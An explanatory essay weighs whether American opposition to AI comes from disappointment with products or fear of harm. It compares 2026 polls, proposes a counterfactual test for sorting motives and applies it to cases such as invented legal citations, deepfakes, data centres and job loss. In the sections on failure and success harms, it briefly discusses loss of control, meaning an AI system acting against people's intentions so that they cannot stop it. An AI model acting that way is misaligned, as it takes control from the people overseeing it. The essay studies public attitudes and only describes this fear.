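# Whether disappointment or danger drives public opposition to AI

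## Public opposition to AI and the two explanations for it

Public opposition to artificial intelligence ranges from negative answers in opinion polls to organised campaigns against the data centres that run AI systems. In the United States, opposition grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2026, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, even though more of them used it every year.

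People who study or sell AI offer two main explanations for public opposition to it. The first is disappointment. AI products work badly or do little that ordinary people want, and people resent that the products fall short of what was promised. The second is danger. People expect AI to harm them or their society, and they may expect this because AI works well, as when software does bookkeeping well enough to threaten a bookkeeper's job.

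A general dislike of new technology explains little of the opposition to AI. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman cites older polls showing that Americans mostly welcomed the internet in 1999. In 2015, when social media was still fairly new, 71% said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and only 17% said the effect was negative. That goodwill was gone by 2022, so people already distrusted the companies selling AI when it arrived.

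### What the polls show

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked American adults every year since 2021 how they feel about AI's growing place in everyday life: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the whole series. The last column below adds the share of adults who told Pew they use ChatGPT, a question Pew first asked in 2023.

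| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Use ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the level has barely changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its latest sample of 3,488 adults, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would land within 1.8 points of the answer from the whole adult population. Movement between 50% and 52% is therefore too small to interpret.

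The total stayed flat because opposite changes in two age groups roughly cancelled out. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults using AI chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, with about half of the 2026 users using them daily. Pew changed its wording in between, from "have you ever used" a chatbot to whether people "ever use" one. The older wording also counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change probably makes the growth look smaller than it was. In the same 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI to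 be bad for them and 23% expecting it to be good.

People who use AI more often are less likely to expect it to have a negative effect on the country, but even heavy users are not optimistic as a group. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, groups respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among non-users, 54% expected a negative effect and 9% a positive one. Among light users, who had used it between once and "a few times", the figures were 40% and 14%. Heavy users split evenly, at 29% each.

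### Five surveys, five questions

Any single poll question can mislead. Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys to see how much depended on the wording. Besides Pew's and Annenberg's, he included the Gallup and Bentley University survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the telephone survey reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

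| Survey | 2026 dates, adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | 22–28 June, 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May, 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March, 1,397 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | none offered | 34% |
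| Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | – | 2% "extremely good" |

In all five polls, negative answers outnumber positive ones, but the size of the gap varies. Pew found almost six worried people for every excited one, Annenberg found about two pessimists for every optimist, and Quinnipiac found fewer than two.

Much of that spread comes from the middle answer. Many people choose it when pollsters offer it, including 37% in Pew's survey and a majority in Gallup's. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but 39% of Gallup's respondents chose harm, compared with 55% of Quinnipiac's, who had no "equal amounts" option. The middle answer can't explain the whole gap, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives. Still, it seems to draw more people away from the positive answer than from the negative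 one, since positive views stand at 9% in Gallup's survey and 34% in Quinnipiac's.

Trends depend on the question too. While Pew's figure stayed flat, the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose again to 39%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points in less than a year. Either claim, that opposition is growing or that it has levelled off, can be supported with a reputable series. The safe claims are that the balance of opinion is negative and that it has not turned positive anywhere.

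Roser left out many other polls because they used opt-in panels, which anyone can join. The five surveys in the table use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four questioned members of standing panels recruited mostly by writing to random addresses. A margin of error is meaningful only when people are selected at random. People in opt-in panels select themselves, often for small rewards, and nobody can calculate how far they differ from everybody else. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners on a panel, but not for having pensioners who think differently from other pensioners.

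Opt-in polls can have large errors. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth", but when Pew put the same question to its random panel, the figure was 3%. Opt-in polls about AI call for extra care because people who answer online questionnaires in their spare time quite possibly use chatbots more than other people do.

Poll answers are the weakest form of opposition to AI. Even a poll with a good sample measures only what the pollster asked, and someone who is "more concerned than excited" about AI may want no restrictions on it.

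### What opponents do

Some people refuse to use AI. Pew's figure of 51% of adults who don't use chatbots includes them, but it also includes many people who have no need of one, and it doesn't distinguish the two groups. Others complain, or punish a company for using AI. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which half of US consumers preferred to buy from brands that keep generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) out of their advertising and messages. In July 2026, viewers of the YouTuber Hank Green accused him of letting ChatGPT write a script. Green denied it but admitted to relying too heavily on AI for research, and then published rules limiting his own use. Students booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for praising AI in a graduation speech.

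Refusing AI at work is harder, since, as Krugman notes, many employers now push their staff to use it. An extreme case is Chad Whitacre, a software developer who left the technology industry in May 2026 and called AI "the last straw". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the typewritten letter in which Whitacre announced this, along with a post Whitacre wrote in February. Whitacre had earlier spent three days of more than twelve hours each with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and found it intoxicating, so a bad product did not drive him out. The experience began to trouble him afterwards, when he was away from the machine.

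The share of Americans who would oppose a new data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys. Their broader views of AI did not change over the same four months, according to the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). People can apparently turn against a nearby data centre without thinking any worse of AI, so data centre fights, and the local votes that have followed, are an unreliable guide to opinion about AI. In national politics, Senator Bernie Sanders called in August 2026 for a pause on developing more advanced systems. Krugman judges that most of the industry's spending on friendly candidates has failed.

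### Two chief executives, two diagnoses

Brian Chesky, who runs the home-rental company Airbnb, gave a clear version of the disappointment explanation in August 2026 on *Power Players*, a Yahoo Finance podcast with Brian Sozzi. "Regular people in the United States do not like AI," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says companies need to start building useful AI*. He blamed this partly on the industry talking about AI badly and partly on a shortage of products that ordinary people could love, such as a doctor on demand for people who can't afford one. Of 175 startups in a recent batch at Y Combinator, the investment firm on whose board Chesky sits, 159 were building for businesses.

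In *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says AI writes 60% of its code*, Glodek (2026) reports that Chesky told investors AI was the best thing ever to happen to Airbnb. His complaint is that the benefits have gone to companies. The Next Web's *Airbnb’s CEO says nobody builds AI for normal people* objects that startups sell to businesses because businesses pay, and that licensing and liability, more than the quality of the models, keep patients from having an AI doctor. If that is right, better models alone would not fix the problem Chesky describes.

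The disappointment explanation is also incomplete, because a lack of benefits explains why people would be indifferent to AI but not why they would be hostile to it. Explaining hostility requires something more, such as bad AI that people can't avoid or promises they feel were false.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested that danger drives the opposition. In June 2026 he told Bradley Olson and Tina Li of the Wall Street Journal that companies cannot announce that "all white-collar jobs are gone and this could even be a weapon" while also claiming all the electricity for their data centres. He added in the interview, *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*, that a better story won't be enough and that the industry must do the work of "earning the social permission". Read strictly, his remarks describe a bargain the public would refuse. Krugman makes the stronger claim that the public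 is afraid because the companies told it to be. His main example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

Amodei rejects this. In remarks that Willison reposted in August 2026, he agreed that the public views AI negatively but attributed this to decades-old distrust of companies and governments. He added that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Although Amodei is best known for warning about AI's dangers, his view is closer to Chesky's.

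All three have something to sell or defend. Airbnb has its own AI lab, Microsoft lacks a leading model and is promoting cheaper ones, and Amodei was defending his own warnings. Their remarks are useful as statements of the two explanations but poor evidence for either. Chesky's one statistic counts startups, which measures supply rather than public feeling.

### Why the cause matters

*Deployment* means putting a finished AI system to work where people encounter it, such as in a search engine or a call centre, as opposed to developing it. *Alignment measures* are rules or public spending meant to keep AI systems doing what people intend and under human control. They include testing before release, outside audits, compulsory accident reports, and money for safety research. The general aim is popular. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten Americans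 want their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

*Salience* is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, which can be very different from what they tell pollsters who ask about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Legislators know that this figure doesn't show how many of those people would change their vote over it.

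If AI keeps improving, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If opposition is mostly about disappointment, it will shrink as products start to work, and politicians who campaign against bad AI will lose their audience. Companies would then do best to ship better products and wait. If opposition is mostly about danger, it will grow, because more capable systems can take more jobs and do more damage, and only a reduction in expected harm would calm people. Pew's figure has not fallen since 2023 even though AI has become much better, which at first glance favours the danger explanation. However, products can lag behind models, and people may be judging the products.

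The difference between the two explanations could matter most for alignment measures, which are meant to deal with powerful systems. If people oppose AI only because it doesn't work, they have little reason to ask for these measures, and will have even less once it does work.

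## How to tell disappointment from danger, and from objections that are neither

A patient may want a hospital to withdraw its medical chatbot because the advice is bad, while a nurse there may want it withdrawn because the advice is good enough to replace her. Both would tell a pollster that they oppose the chatbot. They differ in what would end their opposition, since a better chatbot would satisfy the patient but alarm the nurse.

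The *counterfactual test* is to ask people that question and class their opposition by the answer. Researchers who study opposition to genetically engineered food already use a version of it. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) asked opponents in Germany whether they would prohibit engineered food plants "regardless of how great the benefits and how small the risks". Anyone who agrees is saying that neither a better product nor a safer one would change their mind. For AI, the test needs separate questions about quality and harm.

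### The test, step by step

1. Name the thing the person opposes. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public resistance to AI feeds on the vagueness of the word. Someone who says they hate AI may be thinking of a chatbot, a data centre or a chief executive.
2. Suppose the product did everything its sellers promise, and nothing else changed. If the opposition would end, it is disappointment.
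3. Suppose instead that the product stayed exactly as good or bad as it is, but the harm the person expects from it went away. If the opposition would end, it is danger.
4. If neither change would be enough, suppose both happened together. Without this step, people with two separate complaints would look like people whom nothing could persuade.

Harm here means losing something people would otherwise have had, such as money, health, work or liberty. Under a broader definition, disappointment and objections of principle would also count as danger. A booking assistant that never books anything is useless but isn't harmful in this sense, and neither is a machine that merely offends someone's principles.

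| Would it end if the product worked as promised? | Would it end if the harm went away? | Type of opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Disappointment |
| Yes | Yes | Danger from AI that fails, which overlaps with disappointment |
| No | Yes | Danger that better AI would not remove |
| No | No, but it would end if both happened | Disappointment and danger, as two complaints |
| No | No, and not if both happened either | Neither |

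Answers to hypothetical questions are guesses, and some people won't guess. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, on public views of gene editing in farming, discusses "taboo trade-offs", in which people find a choice so offensive that they refuse to weigh it. People may also misreport their reasons. According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people with moral objections to AI typically defend them in practical terms, so someone who complains about AI's errors may still object after the errors are fixed.

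A survey that runs only part of the test can also mislead. Simon Friis and James Riley, whose work the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, had 2,357 American adults rate occupations twice, once with AI as it is and once imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply. That covers step 2, but the ratings alone don't show why people still object, because a bookkeeper afraid for her job and a believer who thinks the work belongs to human beings would each object both times. Friis and Riley also built a scale of moral repugnance, which helps to distinguish these two motives.

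### Harm from failure and harm from success

The two main kinds of harm people expect from AI are *failure harm*, which happens because a system does its job badly, and *success harm*, which happens because a system does its job well. Better technology reduces failure harm and increases success harm.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology caused harm by failing. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Police arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match. Someone who opposes AI because of cases like these is both disappointed and afraid, and a system that worked would address both feelings.

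Raji and colleagues think critics of AI neglect failure. Critics who worry about misuse, manipulation and runaway machines often assume that the machines work, and so repeat the sales pitch of the companies they criticise. Arguing from failure is also simpler. If a product works, people have to weigh its harms against its benefits, but if it doesn't, it shouldn't be on the market.

In 2022 they called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature" because AI must work before it can work too well. That reasoning still holds, but it is no longer enough to dismiss the fear. By February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) could cite criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.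 Harms like these come from AI that works, as does the loss of a job to software that does it well.

*Loss of control*, meaning that an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can't stop it, is harder to place. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. That's right in the sense that a system that escapes control has not done what anybody wanted. But a weak system that disobeys is only a nuisance, and the threat grows with ability unless control improves as fast. Loss of control is a success harm if "works" means "does difficult tasks well", which is mostly what companies promise and customers complain about, but a failure if it means "does what people intend". The first meaning is more useful for sorting public opposition, though a person can fear powerful AI and still want it to work in the second sense.

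Success also depends on whose purpose the system serves. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, criticizes the habit of dismissing AI as hype, using examples such as the US State Department's use of AI to search for visa holders whose speech offends it. A tool that picks out the wrong people still increases deportations, and its unpredictability frightens others into silence. A student whose visa the government cancelled by mistake has suffered a failure harm, but for an official who wants more deportations and quieter students, little has gone wrong.

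### Running the test on hard cases

Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about material that AI made up. One entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, in which a lawyer relied on ten cases that ChatGPT had invented. This is a clear example of harm from AI failure, because the complaint would end if chatbots cited only real cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at about 712 decisions in December 2025, and it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026). The models need not have got worse, since the count would also rise if more lawyers used them or more judges looked for fakes. Visible failures can therefore increase for some time even as AI improves.

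**Low-quality AI videos.** People use "slop" for several complaints about these videos, though the word suggests plain disappointment. An essay quoted in Belshaw's *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* points out that the silly videos often succeed with viewers, and that this takes a good understanding of what short-video audiences like. Better videos would satisfy viewers who find the current ones ugly, but they would be worse for viewers who resent sorting the fake from the real, because better fakes are harder to spot. The journalist Jason Koebler, whom Willison quotes, makes the second complaint about AI writing, which he finds impossible to avoid and exhausting to filter.

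**AI art.** Illustrators who compete with AI pictures are worse off when the pictures improve, so their objection is about danger. Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, adds the complaint that companies trained their models on copyrighted work, often without asking or paying the people who made it. Consent and payment would satisfy some artists, so their objection also counts as danger. Others would still say that a picture nobody made isn't art, which is an objection about neither danger nor disappointment. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this kind of objection is common, since most opponents of AI art in its samples disregarded the risks and benefits.

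Someone who dislikes Google's AI Overviews because the summaries contain mistakes is disappointed. Someone who would dislike accurate summaries just as much, and only wants the old page of links back, is neither disappointed nor worried about danger. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) found workarounds but no off switch. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Google still offered none in early November 2026, even to schools. An academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) says that an off switch is technically possible.

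Other people have been given an opt-out. Fortune (2026) reported that British regulators had ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI search features, which the regulators called a "world first". Before that, publishers who refused also lost visibility in ordinary search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026). On 30 November, Google announced in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) that users could keep their search history and still stop the company from training AI on it. But neither setting lets searchers refuse the AI summaries.

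**Deepfakes** are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals using AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, though nobody has good figures on how common this is. The victim is usually not the customer, for whom the product has worked. Unlike invented citations, deepfakes do more harm as the technology improves, because they become more realistic.

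Blix and Glimmer argue that software can push down pay even if it does a job badly, because an employer only has to believe that a cheaper substitute is good enough. They compare this to fast fashion, which took over much of the clothing market with worse clothes at lower prices. Telling workers that AI is overrated therefore won't reassure them. Opposition to AI over layoffs counts as a response to danger whether the software does the job well, as people usually fear, or badly.

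Workers' behaviour can also hide their reasons for opposing AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,400 office workers, half of them senior executives, in the United States, Britain and Europe. Among employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some deliberately turned in poor work to make AI look ineffective, so some apparent evidence that AI fails may come from people who fear it will succeed. The 29% is a loose measure of opposition, however, because it includes people who typed company secrets into unapproved chatbots, and they may be keen on AI.

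**A data centre that raises electricity bills.** Neighbours pay more whether the AI inside is brilliant or useless, and if it is brilliant, people will use it more. Cheaper power or a rebate would satisfy those who object to the bill, and better AI would not, so by the test this is danger. But it fits poorly as a harm from AI failing or from AI succeeding, because an aluminium smelter drawing the same power would raise bills just as much. It is better treated separately, as a local cost of running AI. Counting it among fears about AI itself would make the public look more worried about the technology than it is.

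### Objections that are neither

Three kinds of opposition survive even if AI works well and does no harm. Each needs a further question to identify it.

A *principled objection* is the belief that using AI for some purpose is wrong in itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures it by agreement with three statements, including that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The study separates this from opposition that depends on consequences, such as how many civilians an autonomous weapon would kill. The distinction also applies outside war. For example, a family might refuse an AI priest however good its sermons were.

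Jauernig and colleagues note that most people who think principles matter also think consequences matter. Someone with a sincere but limited objection to AI therapists might therefore accept them if they were good enough. The counterfactual test would record that person as disappointed, so it probably undercounts milder principled objections.

The objection of Chad Whitacre, the developer who left the technology industry, is hard to classify. In the letter that Willison reproduces, he proposes to live as "AI Amish", with the technology of about 1980. He accepts cars and light switches because they don't make him into something he hates, and he says AI does. That could be an objection on principle or a report of harm to his own character. The test can't settle which, because he wants the change in himself removed.

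*Imposition* is the complaint that AI is forced on people who did not choose it. Opposition is of this kind if it would end once the person could refuse AI without penalty. An employee who may decline the company's chatbot but gets a worse review for it does not have that choice. In *Of Course They Booed*, Watters describes students who booed graduation speakers who praised AI as people who had no choice in the matter and had to listen to the wealthy tell them so. Some had probably just received an automated rejection from an employer.

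The third is distrust of the people who profit. The test is whether the opposition would end if somebody else owned the technology, or if its owners had to share the gains. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) argues that people in English-speaking countries judge AI by their memories of lost industries, expensive housing and flat wages, while people in China are more positive about it because their leaders have raised living standards since 1979. One comparison between countries that differ in so many ways is weak evidence, but the remedies that follow from the argument, such as windfall taxes and part-public ownership of AI companies, are unrelated to product quality.

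Distrust also interferes with the other remedies. The counterfactual test is based on the assumption that the harm is gone. In real life, someone has to tell the public that it is gone, and distrustful people doubt whoever tells them.

### Krugman, Sun and Patel

Much of the commentary on why people dislike AI argues for causes that the choice between disappointment and danger leaves out. In June 2026 Krugman listed five causes, which he thinks reinforce one another:

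- the AI companies frightened people with their own predictions;
- employers and technology companies force AI on people;
- data centres make its costs visible;
- technology companies had lost the public's trust before AI arrived;
- people associate AI with the very rich men who promote it.

By the test, the list contains a success harm, an imposition, a local cost and two kinds of distrust, but almost no complaint that AI works badly. Krugman complains of "enshittification", the decay of once-good online services as their owners squeeze money out of them, but he blames it for the loss of trust in the companies. A reader commenting under the essay did complain about AI's performance, saying that AI is everywhere "even though it doesn't work as well as humans".

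Krugman thinks the companies talked up disaster to impress investors and scare businesses into buying. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* suggests a different motive, that fear distracts the public from present harms and helps the companies gain a say in their own regulation. Both are inferences about the companies' intentions. The source of a fear doesn't determine its type. A worker who fears for her job because of Dario Amodei's warnings will stop being afraid when the job looks safe, so her fear still counts as danger.

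Krugman contrasts the backlash against AI with the welcome Americans gave the early internet, and Gruber (2026) extends the contrast to the smartphone. This is weak evidence for any one cause of the backlash, because AI differs from the early internet in several ways at once. People chose to go online, the companies selling access were not predicting mass unemployment, and the industry still had a good reputation. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey also distinguishes technologies that enable new tasks, like the telescope, from those that replace workers, like the power loom, and expects people to resist the second group. On that view, the early internet's popularity would be a poor guide to AI's prospects.

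That distinction reached the AI debate through the writer Jasmine Sun, who quotes Frey. Sun (2026), *AI populism's warning shots*, published days after attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defines *AI populism* as a worldview that treats AI as an elite political project to resist. People who hold it believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public for the sake of layoffs and surveillance. They "don't really care whether ChatGPT is personally useful", she writes. If she is right, better products won't win them over. She thinks only a grand bargain that answers the public's main fears and redistributes the gains would do so.

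Sun's examples range from neighbours who block data centres to the people who attacked Altman's house. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects to this breadth in *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*. He writes that the man suspected of throwing a petrol bomb at the house seems to have feared human extinction, while people at zoning meetings worry about pollution and energy prices. In his view, the two groups have nothing in common except that both are a problem for the AI industry. He accepts Sun's claim that AI now matters to far more people than the few specialists who used to care about it.

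The counterfactual test supports Karpf. A cap on household electricity bills might satisfy the zoning campaigners, but it would do nothing for somebody who expects extinction. Sun's term better explains how both groups could end up voting for the same candidate. Her claim about usefulness fits committed opponents better than it fits the public, since Annenberg found that frequent users were less pessimistic.

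In *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, rejects Altman's view that AI needs better marketing. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users when Patel recorded the essay in spring 2026, and he argues that advertising can't override people's own experience. He blames "software brain", the habit of seeing the world as a set of databases that code can control. This habit suits business, where much of the work already consists of software running in loops. But Apple, Google and Amazon have tried for more than a decade to interest ordinary people in automating their homes, and have mostly failed. AI requires people to give up more, since it becomes useful only when they hand over their files, messages and calendars, and many of them feel watched.

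Patel makes two arguments with different implications. One is that people are reacting to bad experiences, such as error-strewn summaries and feeds full of slop. That is disappointment, and better products would help. The other is that people don't want their lives automated at all, which is closer to an objection of principle and would remain even if the automation improved. The smart home gives the second argument only limited support, because people are indifferent to voice-controlled lamps but angry at AI. Patel explains that anger only by adding lost jobs, energy use, surveillance, and AI put in front of people who never asked for it, and by then he has used nearly every explanation on offer. The second argument is also hard to square with the 900 million users he cites, since a good many of them must want at least some tasks done for them.

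### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easiest to tell apart by what they predict would happen to opposition after each of three changes. AI could become more reliable at what it already does. It could become more powerful and do things it can't do now. Or people could gain the right to refuse it without a penalty, in which case some objectors would quietly opt out and others would keep objecting on behalf of everyone else.

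Sun worries that AI could become strong enough to wreck livelihoods before it is good enough to cure diseases, in which case disappointment and danger would grow together. Several rows of the table can also apply to one country, or even one person, so total opposition in a country could stay flat while the reasons for it change completely.

| Source of opposition | AI becomes more reliable | AI becomes more powerful | People can opt out |
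|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Falls | Falls if the gains reach everyday products | Falls, as unhappy users leave |
| Danger: failure harm | Falls, unless institutions respond by checking less | Uncertain: fewer errors, but more decisions handed to AI | Little change, since victims such as benefit claimants are often not the users |
| Danger: success harm | Rises for jobs and deepfakes; falls for loss of control if "reliable" includes obeying people | Rises | Little change, since nobody can opt out of a job market |
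| Danger: local costs of data centres | Rises if use grows | Rises if power demand grows | Falls only if a community can refuse the site |
| Principled objection | No change | No change, or rises as AI enters more areas of life | Falls a little, though many object to other people's use too |
| Imposition | Little change | Rises if companies push AI into more places | Falls sharply |
| Distrust of those who profit | Little change | Rises, as the owners gain wealth and influence | Falls a little |

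## What people say when asked why

Pollsters rarely ask people what would end their opposition to AI. They ask what worries people about it or why people don't use it, and readers can apply the counterfactual test to the answers. Answers people write themselves are the most useful, because a pollster's list suggests reasons they might not have thought of.

### Reasons in people's own words

Between 9 and 15 June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate the benefits and the risks of AI for society as a whole. It then asked half of them for the main reason they rated the risks high or low, and the other half for the main reason they rated the benefits high or low. People who chose "medium" or weren't sure got no follow-up question. Pew sorted the replies into categories, and some replies went into more than one. Pew's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the full results.

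Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% of adults rated AI's risks high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. Of the 1,515 people who explained a high risk rating, 27% wrote about AI eroding human abilities and connections. Most of that group expected people to become dependent on AI, think less or grow lazy. Another 18% wrote about the accuracy of information, 17% about human control of AI, 11% about scams, hacking and other bad uses, and 9% about jobs. One man in his sixties wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI".

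Among the 421 people who told Pew why they rated AI's benefits low, the most common answer was again the erosion of human abilities and connections, at 32%. Disappointment was less common, even though the obvious reason to rate the benefits low is that AI doesn't do much. Only 9% said they disliked AI or found it unnecessary, 8% called it unproven or said they didn't trust it, and 3% mentioned mistakes. Many people therefore answered a question about usefulness by naming a harm. Some may have meant that the harm cancels out the benefits, and others may have taken the chance to say that they don't like AI. The margin of error for a group this small is about five points, so the order of the smaller answers means little.

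The same survey asked more directly whether people feel oversold. Among those who had heard of AI, about 22% thought it was being "made a bigger deal than it really is," 38% thought the opposite, and 38% thought the descriptions were about right. Quinnipiac University Poll found something similar in March 2026, when 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8% said slower. People can be disappointed by a particular chatbot and still believe that AI in general is a big deal, but these answers don't suggest that the public thinks AI as a whole is a failure.

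### Sorting the answers

The table below sorts Pew's categories by the counterfactual test. The numbers are mentions per 100 people in each group. They add up to 110 and 93 because some people gave several reasons and others gave none that Pew could use. The box was blank for 16% of people who saw high risks and 22% of those who saw low benefits.

| Type of answer | Pew's categories | Risks high | Benefits low |
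|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes mistakes | Mistakes, including made-up facts | 3 | 3 |
| Doubt that AI works | Unproven or untrustworthy AI; distrust of its data | 7 | 9 |
| Dislike or lack of need | General dislike; AI is unnecessary | 1 | 9 |
| Misinformation | AI promotes misinformation | 6 | 3 |
| Harm that better AI would not remove | Dependence and laziness; loss of creativity, relationships or humanity; damage to education and art; fakes that are hard to spot; scams and hacking; job loss; privacy; inequality | 68 | 56 |
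| Loss of control | Nobody controls AI; AI takes over | 17 | 8 |
| Distrust of those who profit | Distrust of technology companies | 2 | 1 |
| Hard to place | "Safety"; unknown effects; the environment | 6 | 4 |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Makes us less human" could be an objection of principle, but it has only 3 mentions in either column. The placement of dependence matters far more, because it has 22 mentions among people who saw high risks and 27 among those who saw low benefits. It belongs with the harms that better AI would not remove, because people don't come to depend on a machine that keeps getting things wrong.

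The result depends much more on what counts as disappointment. The next table starts with the strictest definition and adds one kind of answer at a time.

| Answers counted as disappointment | Risks high (of 110) | Benefits low (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only | 3 | 3 |
| Add unproven AI and distrust of its data | 10 | 12 |
| Add dislike or lack of need | 11 | 21 |
| Add misinformation | 17 | 24 |
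| Add trouble telling what is real | 28 | 27 |
| Add loss of control | 45 | 35 |

Pew's 18% for accuracy of information includes only 3% that is plainly about AI's own errors, so it shouldn't all be counted as disappointment. The largest part, 11%, is about fakes and the difficulty of telling what is real, which gets worse as AI improves. Another 6% is about misinformation, which could mean that chatbots get facts wrong or that people use them to lie. A man in his thirties clearly meant the second, since he wrote that AI can create misinformation "a lot faster than people can".

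The last row is right only if "works" means "does what people intend" rather than "does difficult tasks well". Under the second meaning, the most defensible totals are 10 or 11 of the 110 mentions among people who see high risks, and between 12 and 21 of the 93 among people who see low benefits. People in both groups mention danger far more often than disappointment.

Pew's results overstate danger's lead, though, because its question asked about risks, which invites people to name dangers, and about society, which discourages them from mentioning personal frustrations such as a chatbot botching a flight booking. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling firm Civiqs, ranked the reasons differently. Civiqs questioned more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and found that two thirds didn't trust AI to be safe and half didn't trust it to be helpful. The main reason people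 gave in their own words for calling AI unsafe was that it produces inaccurate information, ahead of malicious use and weak regulation. AI's errors therefore ranked near the bottom in Pew's open-ended poll and at the top in Civiqs' poll from the same summer. The difference may come from the word "safe", from how each pollster coded the replies, or from both.

### Why people don't use it

In February 2026, Pew asked adults who never use chatbots, about half the population, whether each of five things was a reason they don't. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

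| Reason offered | Major reason | Minor reason | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | Indifference, unless a better chatbot would interest them |
| Worried about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | Danger |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 30% | Disappointment |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | Neither |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% | Neither |

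Accuracy comes up much more often here than it did when people answered in their own words. Pew was asking non-users about their own decision, which gave them good reason to think about the quality of the product. It also listed accuracy as an option, and agreeing with a listed option takes little effort. The list left out jobs, the environment and moral objections, so the survey can't show how common those reasons are among non-users.

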